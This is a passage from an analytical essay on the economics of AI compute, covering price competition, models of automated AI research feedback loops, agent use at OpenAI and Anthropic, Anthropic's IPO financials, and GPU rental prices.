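There are signs of this kind of competition. Zhu finds that new models tend to launch at prices close to those of the models they surpass, so buyers receive much of the benefit. Emberson and Roodman suggest that a developer with a new capability can charge a premium only until its rivals catch up, though they didn't test this. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* draws the same conclusion about profits, and asks why customers would stay with a supplier when a better, cheaper service may be only weeks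 or months away.

If a developer had to cut the price of a capability by 47% every quarter and sold the same number of answers each time, its revenue from all later quarters combined would be only about 1.1 times its first-quarter revenue. Altman expects lower prices to bring much more use, which could make up the loss, but the developer would have to nearly double the number of answers it sells each quarter just to keep revenue level.

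## Copies that do AI research

A developer can use copies of its model to improve its own software rather than sell all of their work, and the returns to compute might then grow instead of shrinking. If the copies find a way to run the same model on half as many chips, the developer can run twice as many copies on the chips it already has and use them to look for the next improvement. Copies that do other work, such as processing invoices, bring in revenue but don't make additional copies cheaper to run.

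Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, examines this loop for a fixed stock of chips. They use "software" to mean everything except the hardware, including training methods, data and the tools around a model. They argue that once AI can do every part of AI research, software would probably improve faster and faster. The first such systems could then produce dramatically better ones within months.

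### A model of the loop

Many forecasts of this kind adapt a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how research drives growth. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) applies it to AI. Without its constants, the model is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × R^λ

A is the level of software, which can represent the number of copies that a given set of chips can run. R is research effort, and dA/dt is how fast software improves. As with swarms, doubling the number of parallel researchers multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ. β describes how fast ideas get harder to find. If research effort stays the same, each doubling of A divides A's percentage growth rate by 2^β.

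When copies do all the research, R is the number of chips times A. If the number of chips is fixed, R doubles whenever A does, so each doubling of A multiplies A's growth rate by 2^(λ − β). Each doubling therefore takes less time than the last if λ is larger than β, and more time if λ is smaller.

The table uses a β of 0.5, chosen for illustration. Its first doubling takes six months, which is Eth and Davidson's estimate of the recent pace under human researchers.

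| What extra researchers add | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1.4 | 0.54 | 1.1 years |
| λ = 1 | 0.71 | 1.7 years |
| λ = 0.6 | 0.93 | 3.7 years |
| λ = 0.5 | 1 | 5 years |
| λ = 0.3 | 1.15 | 10 years |
| Logarithmic, starting with 1,000 copies | 1.29, then rising | 23 years |

Ten doublings multiply the number of copies by about 1,000. The first doubling could take much less than six months, because Eth and Davidson expect automated researchers to outnumber today's leading human researchers by orders of magnitude soon after they become possible. A faster start would shorten the doubling times, but wouldn't make a slowing feedback loop accelerate.

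### How much extra researchers add

Eth and Davidson's illustration uses a λ of 1, so twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. A 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, assumes a larger effect. Naam reports that doubling research labour in their model makes software improve 2.6 times as fast, which implies a λ of about 1.4. That is a strong assumption, since Jones's model keeps λ at or below 1 to allow for duplicated work. Ord's estimate for OpenAI's swarms, 0.5 to 0.7, is well below both 1 and 1.4.

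Naam sees logarithmic returns in swarms, which amount to a λ that shrinks as the workforce grows. If the speed of progress is proportional to the logarithm of the number of copies, going from 1,000 to 2,000 copies raises the speed by 10%, while going from one million to two million raises it by only 5%. With a β of 0.5, each doubling would have to raise it by 41% just to keep growth steady. But his curve is based mainly on test scores, not measured research output.

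The history of AI software is more direct evidence, but it gives only the ratio of λ to β. When software improves at a steady rate, growth in research effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In the model, λ/β then equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson's six-month doubling time is the midpoint of two estimates for language models, about eight months for training efficiency and about four for the cost of running a model. They measure research effort by the number of researchers and find that it probably grew more slowly than software. If it had doubled once a year, λ/β would be 2.

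The loop accelerates whenever that ratio is above 1, so a low λ is not enough to refute Eth and Davidson. If λ were only 0.2, a ratio of 2 would imply a β of 0.1. Software progress would still accelerate, but each doubling would take 93% as long as the last, instead of 71%. Naam's objection holds only if extra researchers become less useful at numbers far beyond those in the historical record, which is plausible but can't be confirmed from that record.

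Naam's tentative calibration puts the present loop at a tenth to a fifth of the strength it would need to sustain itself. If strength means λ/β, that ratio, x, is between 0.1 and 0.2. Even a loop this weak adds something to the return on new chips. If a developer's stock of chips grows steadily and copies do all the research, software improves 1/(1 − x) times as fast as it would if the copies never got better, which is 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast for Naam's range. Software would improve twice as fast if x were 0.5 and ten times as fast if x were 0.9. The loop could therefore be a good reason to buy more chips even if it fell short of an explosion.

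### Experiments need chips too

The calculation from history attributes all progress to researchers, but their compute for experiments also grew. Suppose research effort is the square root of the product of labour and experiments. Suppose also that labour doubled every year, while experiments and software both doubled every six months. Research effort then grew by one and a half doublings a year and software by two, so λ/β is 1.33 instead of 2.

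If AI takes over the labour while the number of chips stays fixed, whether the loop speeds up depends on how much compute each experiment needs. If that amount never falls, doubling the copies raises research effort by only half a doubling, so the effective ratio falls to 0.67 and the loop slows down. If better software also halves that amount, research effort doubles, the ratio returns to 1.33 and the loop speeds up.

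Eth and Davidson broadly expect experiments to need less compute as algorithms improve, because past improvements made both experiments and training runs more efficient. But researchers may have to test ideas on the largest models, and if they use each saving to train larger ones, each experiment will need as much compute as before. The argument for a feedback loop on fixed hardware seems to depend most on whether experiments come to need less compute.

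*Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's September report on its staff's use of agents, describes compute as a limiting factor that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. The report includes a small natural experiment. On 7 August OpenAI tightened security around Astra because of preliminary evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models in the RL work OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved chips to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. They evidently had other uses ready for the chips, though the figures don't show how much less valuable those uses were.

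### How many researchers can work at once

Even with enough chips, some work has to wait for earlier work. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, usually several times over. In the standard model, by contrast, enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast as long as λ is above zero.

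Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, adds a ceiling on how many researchers can work usefully at once. The ceiling depends on what he calls parallelization technology, such as tools for dividing work among agents. If those tools can coordinate at most 10,000 agents, a developer already running a million gains nothing from running another million, but gains a lot from better tools.

The outcome depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as the number of effective researchers, the conventional forecast holds. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than the level of technology, an explosion still occurs but takes longer. If it rises even more slowly, research may grow faster than it does today, but at a rate that doesn't keep increasing.

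Copies have some advantages over people because they start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and results. Automation could therefore raise the ceiling a great deal in one jump. But copies also share the same biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He still thinks automated research will probably lead to a technological explosion, and mostly disputes forecasts of when it will happen.

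He proposes giving ever larger groups of agents the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. That would help separate the effect of crowding from the effect of ideas getting harder to find, which historical growth rates cannot do.

### Accelerating growth need not be explosive

In the standard equation, software reaches infinity on a particular date when λ is larger than β. With a λ of 1, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 20 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this, and he attributes the result to the assumption that improvements feed back continuously. In practice they come in steps, because copies have to design, train and test a new model before it can help with the next one.

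Ord calls the length of one step the generation time. If every step takes at least a month, at most 12 steps fit into a year, and 12 finite improvements can't add up to infinity. To reach infinity in a finite time, generation times would have to shrink towards zero quickly enough for their total to stay finite. Steps of two years, one year, six months and so on add up to four years. Steps of one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit.

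In the table's λ = 1 row, the seventh doubling takes about three weeks. If training a new model takes at least a month and each new model brings one doubling, progress settles at one doubling a month from around that point. That is still a 4,096-fold improvement in a year. Ord's best guess is similarly that growth will speed up while machines replace people in the research process, continue at a fast but steady rate, and finally level off.

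He also warns that nobody can tell from a few months of measurements whether growth is heading for infinity, because that depends on the curve's entire future. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would be alarming, but continuing that pattern would never produce an infinite value. A company whose returns rise for a year therefore can't conclude that they are unbounded.

The model also describes growth in efficiency, which gives a developer more copies but doesn't necessarily make any copy smarter. Ord points out that even unlimited compute might not help today's methods in fields where no verifier can score the answers.

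### What OpenAI gets from its agents

Agents already do part of the research at the leading laboratories, so outsiders can compare some inputs with results. OpenAI's November report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), states that its median researcher used more than $600 of agent time a day at list prices in mid-August. By October the median was $2,400 and the 90th percentile was $23,000. Over a year of 250 working days, the October figures come to $600,000 and $5.75 million per researcher. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian article on the report, adds that daily agent time per researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour workdays.

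OpenAI presumably pays less than its list prices to run its agents, but the chips they use can't serve customers or train models at the same time. Heavy use also doesn't prove that the last dollar was well spent. If researchers don't pay for tokens from their own budgets, they have a reason to keep adding agents until another one wouldn't help, well past the point where an extra agent costs more than it's worth.

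OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its people. If a team's output were proportional to its compute, the 30% answer would imply that agents raise output by about 43% (1/0.7 ≈ 1.43). The implied gain is smaller if returns to compute diminish. These answers suggest a substantial benefit from having agents at all, but the marginal return depends on what staff would give up to go from $2,400 a day to $4,800, and OpenAI doesn't report asking that.

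Naam's comparison of 124 times the tokens with 1.6 times the experiments comes closer to a marginal return, but the exponent of about 0.1 that it implies is weak evidence about λ. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work* reports the same 124-fold rise for the typical research employee since December. That employee had barely used agents before, so the multiple starts from a very small base. OpenAI's September report confirms that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but notes that its available compute had also grown significantly. That growth could account for some or all of the extra experiments. On the other hand, agents may have helped researchers choose better experiments, which a count would miss.

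Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents finished on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. The rates varied widely by type of work.

| Research task | Agents succeed |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
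| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

Each improvement in these rates could be worth more than the last. Suppose a researcher's job consisted entirely of two-to-four-hour tasks, and each success by an agent saved all of that time. At a 23% success rate, the researcher would get through 1.3 times as much work as without agents, and at 46% about 1.85 times. Two more rises of the same size would bring this to 3.2 times at 69% and 12.5 times at 92%. The gains grow because each rise leaves people with less to do. But this holds only while human time is the limit, and experiments take just as long whether a person or an agent launches them.

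The actual time saved is smaller, because someone has to catch the failures. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. Researchers may also have changed which tasks they gave agents as the models improved, so the rise in success rates is not a clean measure of progress.

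In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses a stricter standard, the length of task that agents can complete 80% of the time. He estimates about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for faulty tools and ambiguous requests, and about nine minutes at Google. Projections from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. His figures are a good reason to distrust forecasts based on benchmarks. They are weaker evidence about value, since an agent that finishes nearly half of its half-day tasks can be well worth running if a researcher can spot the failures quickly.

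Agents seem to contribute least to research ideas. iXBT reports that OpenAI's post-training and safety researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although one pre-training researcher said an agent had suggested important ones. OpenAI's pace of progress has also changed much less than its use of agents. On its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 a year since late 2024. If the two figures are comparable, progress was about 17% faster.

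### Anthropic's faster year

The evidence for a large effect comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and reported that the company's pace had doubled. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives an estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate on Anthropic's version of the index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the doubling. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026).

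In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. If that were right, and AI had raised the company's pace of progress by a factor of about 1.7, the exponent linking labour to progress would be only about 0.2. But METR considers the polls very weak evidence. If the true productivity gain was threefold, the exponent would be about 0.5. The polls also cover a single month, whereas the index covers a year.

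METR lists reasons its estimate of the acceleration could be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. They and METR could both be right about inputs, since a company can spend more on staff, experiments and agents without training its models on more compute.

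Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say by how much. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group* (2026), he defended the redactions as a way to protect commercial secrets and avoid giving other developers a roadmap.

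METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this. Mowshowitz reads METR's report as showing no strong diminishing returns so far. That is a fair description of the pace of progress, but the return on compute also depends on the cost. A company that doubled its pace by using a hundred times as many agents would have steeply diminishing returns.

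The value of a faster pace also depends on whether rivals speed up too. Suppose a developer has a six-month lead and can charge a premium until its rivals catch up. If agents double only that developer's pace, its lead grows. If agents double every developer's pace, rivals match each new model in three months instead of six. The developer then has twice as many advances to sell, but each one earns the premium for half as long.

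## What spending and revenue show so far

The largest buyers of compute are betting that it will continue to earn back its cost. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2025, and by spring 2026 they planned to spend about $725 billion that year. At the end of October they planned to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

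Capital spending reflects what managers expect, since a data centre earns its money over several years. Cloud revenue is an early sign of whether they are right. The Israeli outlet ynet reported in *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה* that Google Cloud's sales rose 103% in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, and that sales at Microsoft's Azure rose 48% to $33.2 billion. At an annual rate, their combined sales were about $105 billion higher than a year earlier.

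Alphabet and Microsoft plan about $370 billion of capital spending for 2026, or about $62 billion a year if everything they buy lasts six years. The extra sales would cover that annual amount, before counting electricity, staff and interest. This comparison is rough because earlier spending produced most of this year's sales and both companies also use the equipment for their own products.

### Revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI

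Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it listed on Nasdaq in November 2026. Its revenue was $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The 2026 figures are unaudited (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

AI companies more often quote a run rate, which scales up recent sales to a full year. InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude* puts Anthropic's run rate at $9 billion at the end of 2025, about twice its actual revenue that year, and at $47 billion in late May 2026. Run rates normally exceed the year's revenue when a company is growing this fast, so they are a poor match for annual costs.

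OpenAI's figures differ in the same way. Friar's annualised figure for 2025 was over $20 billion, while the company's audited revenue for the year was $13.07 billion. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the journalist Ed Zitron made the audited figure public and the Financial Times verified it. OpenAI's costs came to $34 billion, or $2.60 for every dollar of revenue. It has put off its own listing until 2027, so outsiders know much less about its 2026 results.

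Anthropic spent about $2.76 for every dollar of revenue in 2025, but $1.04 in the first nine months of 2026. Its reported net loss for those nine months, $104 billion, is much larger than that ratio would suggest because $94.3 billion of it was a non-cash charge. The charge arose mostly because the company's rising valuation made its convertible notes (loans that investors can swap for shares) worth more (The Tribune, *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*, 2026).

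### How Anthropic divides its compute

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) estimates that at most 27% of this went to serving paying customers and about 7% to serving free users. At least 66% went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. Anthropic's IPO filing does not separate pre-training from RL, so it can't show how much revenue came from either.

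Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion and brought in $16.29 billion, almost $7 of revenue for each dollar spent. That return also depends on the earlier spending on training that produced the models being sold.

The split is still surprising, because Anthropic says that customers want more compute than it has. The company assigns its chips from a single pool to wherever they are most productive, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). If it does this well, the last chip used for research should be worth about as much as the last one used for customers. So either additional customers would bring in much less than $7 per dollar, or Anthropic expects its research to earn very high returns. We can't tell which from its accounts, because the research will earn money only through future models.

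### The next dollar at Anthropic

The quarterly figures allow a rough estimate of the marginal return. The quarterly compute bills in the table come from the totals in the filing and the revenue per compute dollar that Tom's Hardware reports for the second quarter.

| 2026 | Revenue | Compute | Revenue per compute dollar | Extra revenue per extra compute dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.39 | |
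| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | $3.16 |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 | $1.26 |

A year earlier, Anthropic earned only about 68 cents per dollar spent on compute, so the average return has risen a lot. But it fell in the third quarter, and the return on the added compute fell much further. Partner fees and marketing cost about 19 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half. If they cost the same share in the third quarter, the $1.26 earned per dollar of added compute leaves about $1.02, so the added compute barely paid for itself within the quarter.

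Neither marginal figure isolates the effect of compute. Anthropic orders most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so when demand surged in the second quarter, sales rose much faster than spending on compute. In the third quarter the company spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute, which it says costs significantly more than comparable compute under its long contracts. If the short-term price was double the long-contract price, and Anthropic bought no short-term compute in the second quarter, the extra revenue at long-contract prices would have been about $3 per extra dollar of compute, almost the same as the earlier figure. The fall may therefore be due mostly to the price of compute, with little change in how useful it was.

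Other things changed between the quarters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slower growth to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with those of OpenAI and others, and expects growth to pick up again. He also notes claims that usage is seasonally lower in the third quarter. If most of the added compute went to research, its return will come later or not at all. Anthropic expects to buy more short-term compute in the near term, so its managers evidently think it is worth the price.

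### What old and new chips rent for

Chip rents are a more direct sign of marginal value, because customers rent another chip only if they expect it to be worth the price. Rents for older chips such as the H100 are especially informative, because they would normally fall as newer chips do the same work more cheaply.

By October 2026, renting an Nvidia H100 cost 35% more than in January, and renting the newer H200 cost 160% more, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent. These figures come from the data firm Ornn by way of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Most rents fell in the first quarter and then climbed from the spring, according to a Russian article, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026).

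The level of GPU rental prices is less certain than their direction. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October, one index of actual transactions put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53.

In late November, the shortage showed signs of easing. SpaceX, which rents chips to Anthropic and Google, reportedly cut its price for small clusters of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. It was also seeking a new customer for about 50,000 H200s that Anthropic reportedly would not keep, at about $5 an hour, below the $6.53 average of recent deals. Sen attributes both reports to SemiAnalysis in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, and the companies have not confirmed them.

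Parekh (2026), in *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, treats the price cuts as an early warning of a glut. But analysts at New Street Research think SpaceX merely brought small customers' prices close to what its large customers already paid, according to CafeF's Vietnamese report *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026). CafeF also reports that new American export rules have left spare capacity in parts of Asia, which could lower rental prices even if demand for compute were still growing.

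Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, says rents are falling for clusters of fewer than about 5,000 chips but rising for the large, complete clusters that developers use for training (IT之家, *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁*, 2026, in Chinese). He has an obvious interest in saying so, but other rental prices in late November were also mixed. In the week to 28 November, the B200, a Blackwell chip, rose 4.7% to $9.52 an hour, while the B300 fell 5.7% to $10.85 (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026). Rents for the H100 and H200 also rose.

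If Anthropic gives up the H200s, it may just be replacing expensive compute with cheaper compute. Its executives told analysts in November that the SpaceX deal would not run past the middle of 2027, and more capacity from Anthropic's long-term contracts should have arrived by then. Musk says Anthropic told him it would probably rent much more. From early 2027 Anthropic can cancel the deal on 90 days' notice, and the full SpaceX capacity will cost it $3.1 billion a month. Its decision would be good evidence of whether compute is worth that price, but much weaker evidence of whether it is worth half as much.

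Even the reduced rents seem well above cost, so they would have to fall much further before building another data centre became unprofitable. IT之家 puts SpaceX's planned capital spending at about $30 billion per gigawatt. If each chip, with its share of cooling and networking, draws 2 kilowatts, a gigawatt powers 500,000 chips, and the capital spending is $60,000 per chip. Over five years of continuous use, each chip would cost about $1.40 an hour, before electricity, staff, interest and idle time. If the full cost were three times as high, a rent of $10 an hour would still be more than double it.

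### How a shortage hides a ceiling

High rents show that another chip is valuable at the present scale, but they are little evidence of what a much larger supply would be worth. Suppose a chip-hour costs $2 to supply, and its value to the next buyer starts at $10 and falls by $1 for every million chips in use. With five million chips, the rent is $5, and buyers would keep adding chips up to eight million, where the value falls to the $2 cost. If useful work instead ran out at six million chips, the rent at five million would still be $5, and suppliers would still see eager customers and large profits. The two cases would look the same until supply reached six million.

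Anthropic's statement that demand exceeds its available compute has the same limitation. It also refers to demand at today's prices, which competition holds down. In September, during the shortage, Anthropic introduced models that it said cut the cost of typical work by 25% to 40%. Without rivals, the company would have had more reason to raise prices until demand matched its supply.

Customers' budgets might reveal a ceiling sooner. So far, customers who had spent $100 on Claude a year earlier were spending about $900 by September 2026, even after counting those who cut back or left, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). But many of them were just starting a year ago, and moving from a small trial to regular use can multiply spending ninefold only once. The figure is also an average over customers and over a year, so it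 could hide recent cuts by heavy users. In McKinsey's survey, some heavy users reported that cost limits them.

Microsoft's late deliveries and limits on electricity and data-centre space are prolonging the shortage, and finance is becoming another constraint. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's Italian report *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. According to the same report, Bank of America expects the largest cloud companies to spend as much as $1,163 billion on capital projects in 2027, about $163 billion more than their businesses would bring in.

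A shortage of finance, unlike a shortage of electricity, partly reflects investors' judgement about returns. Lenders who doubt that the next data centre will pay for itself will charge more interest or refuse to lend. If spending slowed for that reason, it would be hard to tell whether compute had stopped being worth buying or investors only feared that it soon would.

### How investors read the figures

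Alphabet's third-quarter results gave investors evidence for both views. Its cloud business doubled, but its advertising sales from search and other channels grew at their slowest pace in five quarters. Its shares then lost nearly $500 billion in value, a record fall, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026). One portfolio manager said investors were asking "how does all this pay off?" The question concerns whole companies because AI can earn a good return in the cloud while reducing profits in Google's older search business.

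Sceptics also point out that some of the spending is circular, because Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, which then buys compute from them. Amazon has invested or promised about $33 billion and Google up to $40 billion, while Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and about $121 billion with Google. Even if Anthropic spent all of the investment on these purchases, it would cover only about a third of them. The rest has to come from customers or other investors, so circular finance exaggerates demand for compute but can't account for most of it.

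In *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Tully (2026) describes a business whose obligations are growing as fast as the business itself, and considers those obligations the bigger worry. Anthropic has agreed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute. About $70 billion is due within 12 months of September, roughly what Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace.

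Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's largest compute deals will cost about $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver everything. To keep compute at 55% of revenue, as in the first half of 2026, Anthropic would need about $187 billion in annual revenue, nearly three times its third-quarter pace. Reaching that would take under three quarters if revenue kept growing at the third quarter's 47%, but almost three years at 10% a quarter. Growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, so past figures are little help in predicting which rate is closer.

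Investors in Anthropic's shares have bet on continued growth. The offer price of $83 valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting all the shares it may have to issue, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That is about 22 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. Analysts' valuations ranged from $92 a share at Morningstar to a two-year target of $155 at Melius Research. Suppliers including Nvidia, Broadcom and Alphabet also bought shares, and they profit from Anthropic's spending whether or not Anthropic does.

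A high share price is weak evidence about the return on compute, since Anthropic could also become more valuable by taking customers from OpenAI. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that Gavin Ezekowitz, an investor who expects Anthropic to do very well, thinks the market may be moving on from "compute at any cost". Ezekowitz expects investors to judge companies by the results they get from their compute. An investor can therefore be optimistic about Anthropic without believing that spending more on compute will always pay off.
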